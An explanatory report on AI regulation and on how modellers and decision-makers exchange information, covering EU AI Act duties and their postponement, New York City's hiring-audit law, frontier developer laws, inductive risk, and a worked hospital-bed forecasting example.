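The provider's instructions must cover foreseeable misuse as well as normal use. But the phrase "when appropriate", in the European Commission's text of Article 13, gives the provider some discretion over whether to report results for particular groups. A provider whose model is less accurate for applicants with career gaps might decide that it does not have to report on them as a group.

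Deployers have duties beyond assigning human oversight and keeping logs. According to the European Commission's text of Article 26, a deployer with reason to think a system endangers people's health, safety or rights must stop using it and alert the provider and the regulator. An employer must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them. A public authority may not use a system that is missing from the EU's database.

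Some deployers must also assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. The European Commission's *Article 27* page lists what they have to describe: how and how often they will use the system, whom it may affect, how it could harm them, how people will oversee it, and what happens if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. A public hospital that scores applicants for nursing jobs would have to do this, while a supermarket chain that scores cashiers with the same software would not. The hospital must send its results to the regulator but does not need approval to go ahead. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act* argues that national authorities may demand more than this from deployers, whereas the Act fixes the duties of providers for the whole EU.

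The applicant is last in the chain. Under the European Commission's *Article 86* text, she can ask the employer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. BEUC (2026), a European consumer organisation that campaigned for this right, says the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. The employer might reply that it interviewed only people who scored 3 or more and that she scored 2. That reply would describe the system's role and arguably the main element of the decision, but it would not help her discover that the software had recorded no degree for her.

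Courts may require more. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a similar right in data protection law, in a case about an Austrian credit check. It held that a person is entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to her data, and that a mathematical formula is not enough.

Much depends on the provider's own judgement at the start. Of the uses that the Act lists by purpose, only biometric systems may need an outside assessor. A provider can also conclude that its system isn't high-risk because the task it performs is so minor, but it must then document its reasoning and enter the system in the EU database. IAPP reports that most teams have opinions about whether a system is high-risk, but few have a written policy or an approved decision.

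A company that breaches most of these duties faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act does not list the impact assessment or the explanation among the duties that carry this fine, so each member state has to set the penalty for ignoring them. The hospital forecast would probably fall outside the whole scheme, because it does not evaluate any individual.

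### Standards that arrived late

An engineer cannot build "an appropriate level of accuracy" without knowing how to measure accuracy and how much is enough. The EU leaves this kind of detail to *harmonised standards*. According to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission asks a recognised standards body to write a standard, reviews the result and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a company following the standard meets the matching parts of the law (a *presumption of conformity*). A company may use another method, but it must show that the method is good enough.

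Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius objected to this arrangement in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) because it leaves value-laden choices to private bodies in which consumer groups have little influence. For example, deciding how many suitable applicants a system may wrongly reject involves a value judgment, though it can look like a technical choice.

The standards bodies then missed two deadlines, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. In May 2023 the Commission asked the two bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on high-risk systems by April 2025. When they had not delivered, it moved the deadline to August 2025, which they also missed.

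The first standard, EN 18286, covers *quality management*, the procedures by which a provider controls how it develops, documents and maintains its systems. Sources date its publication to either July or October 2026 because they refer to different steps. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, the two bodies adopted the standard on 12 July, and it gained legal effect on 14 October through a decision in the Official Journal. Between those dates, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) said that the standard "changes everything".

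For now, the standard helps providers meet only one part of the law, Article 17 on quality management. A company can have excellent procedures for documenting a model that still misjudges people with career gaps. In October 2026 the other standards were still in development, including one on logging, transparency and human oversight, which would do the most to clarify what an overseer needs.

### The case for delay and the case against

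The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and moved the date. The resulting timetable is as follows.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on eight practices; a general duty to train staff in AI |
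| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Article 50 disclosure duties; fines for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of AI-made content by systems already on the market; a ban on "nudification" tools |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices (originally August 2027) |
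| 2 August 2030 | Rules for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities |

Sources differ on when legislators adopted the regulation. The European Parliament's timeline gives 29 May 2026, but the regulation cites a parliamentary vote on 16 June and a Council decision on 29 June. The Council of the European Union's *Voting result* (2026) confirms the Council's date. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* confirms the Parliament's date and reports 423 votes in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions. The May date is probably a mistake for 29 June.

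The official reason for the delay is that the rules were not ready to use. Without standards, each provider would have had to guess what the Act required, and national regulators might have judged the same product differently. Some member states had not yet set up those regulators. The European Parliament and Council concluded that keeping the original date would have raised costs without good reason. Industry agreed, at least in finance, where *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reported relief among lenders.

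One objection is that several duties never depended on a technical standard. An employer can tell an applicant that software scored her, keep logs for six months, or name a competent overseer without one. In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities asked legislators to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as those on transparency. The regulation instead postponed the high-risk requirements together.

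The delay also increases the number of products that may never have to comply. A high-risk system that is on the market before its rules begin to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption covers every identical copy, so a company that sells one copy of its hiring software in November 2027 can keep selling that version for years. The exemption matters less for software that changes often, but it gives providers a reason to describe their changes as minor. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

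Others think the regulation did too little for companies. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real", because legislators postponed the rules without fixing them. If Raposo is right, companies will have the same complaints in late 2027.

Legislators did change some of the Act's requirements. The Act used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they must "take measures to support" that knowledge but do not have to guarantee any particular level of it. The separate duty to give high-risk systems competent and trained overseers remains. A provider that considers its system not to be high-risk no longer has to enter a summary of its reasons in the EU database, although regulators can still ask for its assessment. Employers may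 now process sensitive data such as ethnicity where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, though the new provision does not require them to look for bias.

### What already applies

The European Commission's guidelines confirm that the disclosure duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI. They must also mark generated text, images, audio and video in a way that other software can detect. Deployers must disclose deepfakes. Providers whose content generators were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks.

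These duties apply now but others are postponed, which has an odd result for job applicants. If a chatbot interviews an applicant today, it must be clear to her that she is talking to AI. But until December 2027, the AI Act does not oblige the employer to tell her that the same software goes on to score her from 0 to 5.

The start date of the right to an explanation is less clear. The right belongs to a chapter that the amending regulation did not postpone, so on a literal reading it has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the article that defines them does not apply until December 2027. An employer could argue that no system is covered until then, and that a product already on the market stays exempt after that date. An applicant could answer that legislators would have postponed the right if they had wanted to. Until a court settles the question, she has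 a better chance of getting an explanation under data protection law, if software effectively made the hiring decision.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" to have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, to publish a summary of the results, and to notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using it. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use can count as a separate violation.

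The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the *impact ratio* for women is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 requires an employer to publish a low ratio but not to act on it.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues report that 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%).

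The study cannot show whether the roughly 95% of employers without an audit report broke the law. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does so if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including those of people. Each employer decides whether this describes its own practice. An employer without an audit report may use no such tool, may use one but believe that its recruiters have the last word, or may be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell which of the three is true.

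The same discretion makes the published results hard to interpret. Nearly all the audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. Most tools may be fair by this measure, but an employer with a ratio of 0.6 would have had an incentive to decide that the law did not apply to it.

The rule also gives employers an incentive to use a token reviewer. A recruiter who approves every score could help her employer argue that a person makes the decision, even though her review protects nobody. New York employers also need not record why they think the law does not cover them, whereas the AI Act requires a provider to document why it considers its system not to be high-risk.

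A regulator could demand the facts that outsiders lack, but the city's regulator, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, identified only one case of non-compliance among the 32 companies it reviewed. The New York State Comptroller's auditors examined the same 32 companies and identified at least 17 potential cases, according to *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, published in December 2025. The difference suggests that the department had not looked closely, although the 17 cases are not proven breaches.

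The city had created a duty and a fine, but hardly any information reached the department responsible for enforcing them. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two about such tools in about two years. Applicants seldom know that a tool scored them, so few could have complained. Those who tried might not have reached the department, because the city's helpline misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls on the subject.

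### Duties for frontier developers

Other recent laws concern *frontier* developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. These laws deal mainly with large-scale dangers, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, and would not help an applicant with a low score.

| Measure | What developers must disclose | To whom | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|
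| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Technical documentation and a summary of training data; for the most capable models, a safety framework, risk reports and serious incidents | The EU's AI Office; companies that build on the model; the public, for the training summary | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | A safety framework; a report with each new model; critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The public, for the framework and reports; the state's emergency office, for incidents | Up to $1 million per violation, if the attorney general sues |
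| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A safety framework; safety incidents within 72 hours | The public, for the framework; the state, for incidents | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, if the attorney general sues |
| Federal bills, not yet law | Information for evaluations of advanced models | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | The government could block a dangerous model |

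Developers must meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, but the code of practice is voluntary. They can sign the code and follow it, or show in some other way that they comply. In 2025 most leading developers signed, while Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. The European Parliament's research service notes that the Commission presents the code as comparable to a harmonised standard, but that following it does not create a presumption of conformity. By October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested standards for the models it covers.

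California's SB 53 makes companies' own promises binding. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and addresses catastrophic risks, and must then follow it. If the developer promises to have outsiders test a model before release and skips the tests, the attorney general can sue, whereas breaking a voluntary commitment would have brought only criticism.

But the law does not specify how much risk is acceptable, so a cautious company may bind itself more tightly than a careless one. A developer can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Developers could respond to these rules by promising less. But competitors, journalists and customers can compare the published frameworks, which gives a developer some reason not to have the weakest.

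The main duties apply to developers that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model and earn over $500 million a year. These thresholds are easy to check, but they measure computing effort and company size rather than danger. A company that trains an equally dangerous model more efficiently can stay below the computing threshold. Incident reports in California are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public will depend on the emergency office's anonymised yearly summaries.

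New York's legislature passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act in 2025, but the governor signed it on condition that lawmakers bring it closer to California's law. The amended act still allows less time than California's law to report most incidents, and it creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

In early December 2026, Congress had three major AI proposals before it, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would set up evaluations and leave stronger state laws in place. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go beyond disclosure by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies, so the regulator would not have to rely on what developers chose to report. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act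 would set no binding federal safety standards.

### Two employers under the same law

Suppose the two employers that promised to "ensure human oversight" of the same hiring software are in the EU, and that the high-risk rules apply to them. The first employer's overseer can suspend the software. The second employer's overseer is a hiring manager who spends 15 seconds on each file and can only add a comment.

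Both employers met the principle of human oversight when it was voluntary. Under the AI Act, the second would have to change its manager's job or risk a fine, because a manager who can only comment lacks the "authority" that an overseer must have. Both employers would also have to keep logs and tell applicants about the software. A regulator who asked how often anyone had overruled a score could check the answer against the logs.

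It is less clear whether 15 seconds is enough. Overseers must have the "necessary support", which could well include time, but the Act sets no minimum time. It does not require the first employer's test with planted mistakes, or specify whether catching 35 out of 50 is good enough. A standard could describe how to run such a test, but someone would still have to decide how many suitable applicants an employer may lose for each unsuitable one it avoids interviewing. Legislators have left that decision to standards committees, regulators and courts. If a regulator challenged the second employer in 2028, the regulator's decision might be the first to establish how long an overseer needs to look at a file.

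## What modellers and decision-makers need to tell each other

The AI Act requires a company that sells hiring software to tell employers far more than employers have to tell the company. But the company often chooses the score below which its software recommends rejection, and to choose well it has to know how much an employer minds losing a suitable applicant.

NTIA's *Information Flow* (2024), part of a report on AI accountability by the US government's telecommunications agency, describes how developers and their customers can each lack information the other has. An employer may not know whether the people in a hiring model's training data resemble its own applicants. The developer may not know how customers use the product, and may therefore make inaccurate claims about it or fail to mention its limits. One submission that NTIA cites connects the two problems with an example. A modeller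 may train a hiring model on a company's current staff, who often differ from the people who apply. To correct for this, the modeller needs to know how applicants performed once hired, and only the employer has those records.

### How sure is sure enough

There is also a philosophical reason why a modeller cannot settle such questions alone. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued as follows:

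1. Part of a scientist's job is to accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is an ethical question.
4. Scientists therefore make value judgements as part of their work.

Rudner compares a drug that might contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient with a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. A tester should demand much stronger evidence before passing the drug than before passing the buckles. Philosophers call this the argument from *inductive risk*, the risk of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

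A cut-off in hiring software involves the same kind of judgement. Suppose a model estimates each applicant's chance of being suitable. If rejecting a suitable applicant is as bad as interviewing an unsuitable one, the employer should interview everyone whose chance is above 50%. If it is three times as bad, the cut-off falls to 25%. A company that ships its software with a cut-off of 50% has treated the two errors as equally bad, perhaps without anyone noticing.

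Some of these judgements come much earlier, where decision-makers never see them. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) examines studies of whether dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, cause cancer in laboratory rats. Researchers choose how large a difference between exposed and unexposed rats counts as a real effect. A stricter standard raises fewer false alarms but misses more dangers, and only a better experiment, such as one with more rats, can reduce both errors. Pathologists must also decide which doubtful tissue samples to count as cancer. Whoever interprets the results may then have to assume that there is, or is not, a dose below which dioxins do no harm.

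Henschen (2021) works through an invented experiment of this kind in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* Tumours appear in 25 of 100 exposed rats and 15 of 100 unexposed rats. If dioxin had no effect, the probability of a difference at least this large would be about 4%. A researcher who tolerates a 5% risk of a false alarm would report that dioxin causes cancer, while one who tolerates only 1% would not. The pathologists' choices can matter as much. If they had classed one doubtful tumour in the exposed group as benign, the probability would have been 5.4%, and neither researcher would have reported an effect.

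Henschen nevertheless thinks philosophers trust the argument from inductive risk too much. The risks at each stage add up to an overall risk of error, and scientists can report limits for it, for example by counting every doubtful sample as cancer and then counting none. A regulator who received both results would see that the conclusion depended on a few doubtful samples. This answers part of Douglas's concern, provided the scientists report both results.

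### How many beds to free

The hospital forecast shows what the modeller and the minister each have to contribute. Suppose the institute also forecasts how many beds patients will need in one region, using a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 200. Demand then has roughly a two-thirds chance of falling between 800 and 1,200. The minister has to decide how many beds the region's hospitals should free.

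Let *m* be the harm from one missing bed, which means turning a sick person away, and *i* the harm from one idle bed, which keeps someone else waiting for an operation. Let *F*(*q*) be the probability that demand is no higher than *q*. If the hospitals have already freed *q* beds, one more will prevent harm *m* if demand turns out higher than *q*, and otherwise cause harm *i*. Freeing it is therefore worthwhile as long as

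*m* × (1 − *F*(*q*)) > *i* × *F*(*q*)

The hospitals should stop when the two sides are equal, which happens when

*F*(*q*) = *m* / (*m* + *i*)

If a missing bed is four times as bad as an idle one, the right-hand side is 4/5, so the hospitals should free enough beds to cover demand with 80% probability. That number of beds is the 80th percentile of the forecast, which in a normal distribution is 0.84 standard deviations above the mean, or about 1,168 beds. If a missing bed is 19 times as bad, they need the 95th percentile, about 1,329 beds.

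| Harm from a missing bed | Beds to free | Chance of a shortage | Missing beds, on average | Idle beds, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as an idle bed | 1,000 | 50% | 80 | 80 |
| 4 times an idle bed | 1,168 | 20% | 22 | 191 |
| 19 times an idle bed | 1,329 | 5% | 4 | 333 |

All three rows use the same forecast. If the institute reports only the mean and the ministry frees 1,000 beds, the hospitals have a 50% chance of running short. That choice makes sense only if the ministry considers an idle bed as bad as a missing one.

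The institute could choose a ratio itself. Suppose it assumed a ratio of 4 and recommended 1,168 beds, but the minister would have chosen a ratio of 19. By her own standards, the expected harm would be almost 50% higher than necessary, and she would have no way of knowing. Worse, she might mistake 1,168 for the central estimate and add her own safety margin of 329, and the hospitals would then free about 1,500 beds.

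The calculation also works backwards. If a ministry frees 1,100 beds and so has a 69% chance of covering demand, it is acting as if a missing bed were about 2.2 times as bad as an idle one, whether or not anyone has said so. Parliament can ask the minister whether she agrees with that weighting.

The formula treats every missing bed as equally harmful, but a shortage of 200 beds may be far more than ten times as bad as a shortage of 20. Epidemic forecasts also seldom follow a bell curve. The national forecast, for instance, stretches further above the central estimate than below it, so the institute should read the percentiles directly from the forecast instead of calculating them from a mean and a standard deviation. The minister would still have to say how she compares the two harms.

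### Whether modellers can leave values out

The institute could give the minister the whole distribution and let her choose. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, made this a general objection to Rudner, arguing that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses because their proper job is to assign probabilities to them. His example is a batch of vaccine that is probably free of active polio virus. The evidence might be good enough for vaccinating pet monkeys but not for children. The hypothesis does not specify who will receive the vaccine, and a scientist who does not know this cannot know how much harm a mistake would do.

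Rudner had anticipated this objection. He replied that a scientist who reports a probability of 80% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 80%, and so has still made a value judgement. Henschen rejects this reply, arguing that scientists can assign a probability without also accepting a claim about it, and that in practice they do not assign probabilities to their probabilities indefinitely. They might stop after checking the result, the statistical assumptions and the design of the experiment.

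A more practical reply is that somebody has to produce the probabilities, and their choices can distort them. Suppose the institute derived its standard deviation of 200 from a run of mild winters, when the correct figure was 300. A minister who frees 1,329 beds thinks she has accepted a 5% chance of a shortage, but the chance is nearly 14%. She would have needed 1,493 beds to bring it down to 5%. How hard the institute looks for such a mistake depends partly on how much harm it thinks the mistake would do.

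*Making Uncertainties Explicit* argues that scientists can achieve Jeffrey's ideal if their choices of method add little further uncertainty and if both they and the decision-makers are unlikely to misunderstand or manipulate the probabilities. It concludes that climate science does not meet these conditions. A hospital bed forecast for a familiar winter virus might meet them, but a forecast for the first month of a new virus almost certainly would not.

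Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends Rudner's conclusion that scientists have to make value judgments, as it applies to those who advise governments, partly because of how they have to report their results. For example, an adviser who turns "a 20% chance of a shortage" into "a shortage is unlikely" has in effect decided how worried the minister should be.

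Modellers can avoid much of this by giving conditional advice. Henschen takes an example from the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, in which seismologists are 95% sure that no strong earthquake is coming. Instead of sounding the all-clear, they can tell residents to leave if they think staying at home during an earthquake would be at least 20 times as bad as evacuating needlessly. The exact break-even figure is 19, the same ratio that led to the 95th percentile for beds. Residents who disagree about the ratio can then make different choices from the same forecast.

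The table of beds is also conditional advice, and it leaves the ratio to the minister. But the institute could prepare the table only because it knew that she was choosing a number of beds and that she could end up with too few or with some left idle. So even if Jeffrey is right about the scientist's job, modellers and decision-makers each need information from the other.

### What each side has to say

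The next table lists what the minister needs from the institute, with invented details for the regional forecast.

| From the modeller | Example | Why it matters to the minister |
|---|---|---|
| The question the model can answer | How many beds patients will need in four weeks | The model cannot tell her whether closing schools would help |
| Data and their gaps | Two hospitals report a week late | The latest rise may be missing |
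| Assumptions | People meet as often as they did last winter | A holiday or a new rule could change this |
| Tests on new data | Demand fell within the 90% range in 30 of the last 40 weeks | The ranges have been too narrow |
| Uncertainty | The whole distribution, not only the mean | She can choose a percentile |
| Conditions of failure | A strain that makes people sicker | She knows when to stop relying on the forecast |
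| Rival models | A university team expects 1,150 beds | The institute's range may leave out some of the uncertainty |
| Changes since the last version | The model now uses wastewater data | A jump in the forecast may not mean a jump in infections |

Modellers often give testing the least attention. Boden and McKendrick (2017), in *Model-Based Policymaking*, report that most check whether a model does what they intended, but fewer fully check it against reality. Those who do often reuse the sparse data they built the model on. Many also vary one input to see how much the result changes, but this cannot reveal that they chose the wrong kind of model. Comparing rival models helps with that, but if the teams behind them share the same data and habits of thought, agreement between the models is weak evidence that they are right.

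Modellers also often understate uncertainty. In *Five ways to ensure that models serve society*, Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues (2020) recommend varying everything uncertain at the same time. When three of them did this for estimates of future irrigated land, the results differed more than fivefold. Saltelli and colleagues also criticise precise-looking figures, such as the 510,000 deaths that modellers predicted if the United Kingdom did nothing about COVID-19. The modellers' own analysis, which varied a single input, gave a range of 410,000 to 550,000.

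The minister, in turn, has information that the institute cannot get from any dataset.

| From the decision-maker | Example | What the modeller can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The choice at hand | How many beds to free | Forecast beds, not infections |
| The options | 1,000, 1,150 or 1,300 beds, because hospitals free whole wards | Report a 50%, 23% or 7% chance of a shortage |
| The deadline | Friday at noon | Use a simpler model that will finish in time |
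| The cost of each kind of error | A missing bed is about 10 times as bad as an idle one | Show that 1,300 is the best of the three options |
| The decision | 1,300 beds, and no large indoor events from Monday | Separate mistakes in the forecast from effects of the ban |
| The outcome | Patients needed 1,080 beds at the peak | Correct the model |

Few ministers will say unprompted that being one bed short is ten times as bad as having one bed idle. A modeller can make the question easier by asking whether the minister would leave five beds idle to avoid being one short, and then asking the same about ten and twenty. If the minister won't answer, the modeller can show the chance of a shortage under each option and record which one the minister picks.

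Boden and McKendrick warn that dialogue with policymakers can also lead to "policy-based evidence making", in which the model supports a decision somebody has already made. An institute that hears how much the minister fears a shortage might quietly raise its forecast. Her fears should affect which percentile she uses, but not the distribution itself. Douglas similarly argues that values can help decide how much evidence is enough, but are not evidence that something is true. If the institute publishes the full distribution along with any number it recommends, outsiders can check whether it has kept the minister's fears out of the distribution.

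### Push, pull and the record

According to NTIA, developers can *push* information out, for example in reports and model cards, or other people can *pull* it from a system they can access, subject to protections for privacy, security and intellectual property. NTIA recommends a mix of both, partly required by law and partly voluntary.

Pushing information works best when the recipient would not think to ask for it. A minister is unlikely to wonder whether two hospitals report late, so the institute has to tell her. Pulling is better for questions the sender could not foresee, as when a member of parliament asks what the forecast would have been without those two hospitals. A modeller who pushes everything may bury the crucial warning on page 60, and a right to ask is little use to someone who has no time to ask or gets no reply. One solution is a single page that covers the eight items in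 the first table, with details available on request. The institute also needs someone at the ministry who can answer its questions, such as whether "beds" includes intensive care.

Overseers and the public need a record of this exchange. It should contain the forecast as the minister saw it, the version of the model, the options she considered, how she compared the errors, any warnings or disagreements, her decision and reasons, and, later, the outcome. Somebody has to write most of it before the outcome is known, because once a wave has turned out small, it is easy to forget that 14,000 beds had been a real possibility.

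The official who compares forecasts with hospital returns needs part of this information immediately. To notice that a forecast is failing, he has to know under what conditions the institute expects it to fail. He also has to know whom to call when it does. Parliament can wait longer for the information, but it also needs the minister's reasons. Campbell, Oyefolu and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating AI Into Governmental Public Health Decision Making*, suggest that officials should be able to log their disagreements with a model's output, so that modellers can use these records to retrain the model.

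A minister may not want to publish that she accepted a 20% chance of turning patients away. If she expects the record to appear the next morning, she may write less down or avoid stating a ratio. A government could reduce this problem by giving the record to a parliamentary committee at once and publishing it after the season. Ministers would probably still be somewhat cautious about what they write, but without a record nobody could tell a reasonable gamble that went wrong from a careless one.

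Boden and McKendrick also propose a searchable public archive of every model that governments use as evidence, whether or not its makers have published it. They compare it to the Cochrane Library, which collects reviews of medical research. Such an archive would let a ministry find out how a model had performed elsewhere before relying on it.

### Four frameworks for policy models

Researchers have proposed several frameworks for the use of models in policy, and they differ mainly in whose behaviour they try to change.

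Boden and McKendrick focus on the modeller. They adapt the principles of medical ethics into four criteria: independence, transparency, doing good without doing harm, and justice. Under justice, for example, they ask whether a modeller can estimate benefits and harms for different groups, since a policy that helps on average may hurt some groups.

Saltelli and 21 colleagues argue that modellers must not claim more certainty than their models justify, and that politicians must not "offload accountability to models of their choosing". They also warn against complexity. For example, the US Department of Energy assessed a nuclear waste site in Nevada with a model made up of 286 smaller ones, although a key quantity, the time water takes to seep down to the waste, was uncertain by a factor of a thousand.

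*Framework to guide the use of mathematical modelling in evidence-based policy decision-making* (Oliwa, Guleid and colleagues, 2025) lists five things a country needs before any such exchange can take place: stable funding, trained people, good data, ways to translate results for policymakers, and a culture of using evidence. The list draws on a survey, interviews and workshops with researchers and policy actors, mainly from Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America. If foreign donors pay for the modelling, it may follow their priorities instead of local ones. The paper also advises modellers and officials to discuss the most important questions before decisions are due, so that answers arrive in time.

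Campbell and colleagues follow one AI system through six phases: defining the problem, building and testing the model, fitting it into existing work, using it in an emergency, monitoring it, and reviewing it afterwards. In the first phase, the people involved have to state which decision they face and the consequences of getting it wrong.

| Framework | Asks of modellers | Asks of decision-makers | Leaves open |
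|---|---|---|---|
| Boden and McKendrick | Document the model's history and assumptions; test it on independent data | Help to define the questions and to evaluate the results | How to compare the costs of errors |
| Saltelli and colleagues | Vary all uncertain inputs together; admit ignorance | Demand such analyses; answer for the decision | How to pass on options and deadlines |
| Oliwa and colleagues | Learn to explain results to policymakers | Fund local modelling; discuss questions early | What to say about a particular decision |
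| Campbell and colleagues | Test the model for different groups; get independent review | State the consequences of wrong decisions; review what happened | How to turn those consequences into a threshold |

The bed calculation could fill the gap that Campbell and colleagues leave. In their example, which is very similar to the regional forecast, a state health department predicts demand for beds two to four weeks ahead, and a more severe strain of influenza appears mid-season. The model, trained on milder seasons, predicts too few patients. Epidemiologists who review its forecasts notice within 48 hours and warn the decision-makers. The example illustrates how the exchange should work but is not evidence that it works this way in practice.

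The frameworks differ on how close modellers and officials should be. Oliwa and colleagues found that strong relationships helped officials use evidence, and suggest that modellers spend time working in government and officials in research teams. Boden and McKendrick also want partnerships, but worry more about independence and would put an ethics advisory group between the two sides. A small country with three modellers may have to keep them close to the ministry, but it could still ask a foreign team to check the modellers' most important forecasts.

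None of the four includes a test of whether following it improves decisions. Oliwa and colleagues call for their framework to be evaluated in different settings, and Campbell and colleagues acknowledge that formal arrangements for governing AI do not necessarily improve practice.

### What AI models add

The exchange becomes harder when the institute replaces its mechanistic model with an AI model. An epidemiologist can dispute a mechanistic model's figure for how often people meet or how quickly immunity fades, but an AI model usually contains no such figure.

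In *Toward AI foundation models for epidemics*, Lau, Metcalf and colleagues (2026) still see great promise in AI. They hope to train one large model on past outbreaks of many diseases, then adapt it quickly to a new disease when data are scarce. Some of them have built an early version, CAPE, which they trained on 17 diseases and then adapted to five others, including COVID-19.

A minister who wants to change the outcome may need more than a good forecast. Infections may rise because immunity is fading, people are meeting more often or a new variant has appeared, and Lau and colleagues point out that each cause calls for a different response. They also warn that a model with a good record can make wrong predictions with high confidence when conditions change. They therefore favour hybrid models, which combine learned patterns with a mechanism people can understand.

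A modeller who cannot list an AI model's assumptions can still describe which outbreaks it was trained on and how well it predicted outbreaks outside its training data. *Black Boxes and the Role of Modeling in Environmental Policy Making* (2021) adds that users can learn a lot by changing a model's inputs and watching the results, even if they cannot see its internal logic. It gives the example of a model of unwanted catches in European fisheries, in which fishermen entered what they knew about the fishing grounds before the model combined it with other data. They could see that the model used their knowledge, although its mathematics remained a black box to them.

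However, changing an AI model's inputs shows only how the model responds. If the minister lowers the figure for travel and the forecast falls, infections might not respond in the same way to a real drop in travel. The forecast may reflect a coincidence in the data, for example that people travel less during school holidays, when children also mix less.

Frequent updates also make a model's reliability harder to check. NTIA notes that developers continually update AI systems, and that reports and model cards must keep up. But even a perfectly documented new version starts without a record of real forecasts. Suppose the institute issues one forecast a week and its supplier changes the model every ten weeks. If the model's "90%" ranges contain the true figure only 70% of the time, there is still about a 15% chance that they will contain it in at least nine of the ten weeks, and the fault could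 go unnoticed until the next version replaces the model. The institute can rerun each version on past seasons, but the results will look better than they should if its training data included those seasons.

Some suppliers also withhold information that the institute would have to pass on. NTIA suggests that the information gap between developers and deployers may be especially large for foundation models. An institute that builds its forecast on another company's model may be unable to find out which countries' data the model was trained on. It can ask for a contract that guarantees notice of every update and access for testers, which a national government is more likely to get than a small employer. It can also test the model on its own hospital data, but good results in ordinary winters would not show how the model behaves in an unusual one.

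If the supplier still refuses to answer, the institute should tell the minister exactly what it does not know. Saltelli and colleagues consider this at least as important as reporting what is known. The minister could then free more beds to allow for the extra uncertainty, or ask for a forecast from a simpler model whose assumptions the institute can explain.

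## How that exchange has worked in governments

In 2012 Britain's Department for Transport relied on a model it had developed itself, so no supplier could withhold information about it. Officials still misread the model's results, replaced them with their own figures, and gave the minister an inaccurate account of where those figures came from. In response, the government set out who should commission, build, check and approve its models. Studies of epidemic forecasts and Dutch welfare algorithms describe similar failures, although they rely mostly on what modellers and their colleagues say about their own work.

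### The West Coast rail franchise

The department was choosing a company to run passenger trains on the West Coast Main Line for more than 13 years. A company that promised the government too much money might go bankrupt before the contract ended, so the department could require its owners to commit a loan as a cushion. In August 2012 the department announced that it intended to choose First West Coast over Virgin Trains and two other bidders. In October the government cancelled the competition because officials had made mistakes in setting the loans. It agreed to repay all four bidders' costs, an estimated £40 million according to Out-Law News.

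Officials had calculated the loans with a model meant for a different purpose, working out how the government and the train company would share the risk of an unexpectedly weak or strong economy. The model ran each bid through 500 economic scenarios. The department considered a bid safe enough if the company would fail in at most 22 of them (4.4%). If it failed in more, officials were supposed to raise the loan until the bid met that limit.

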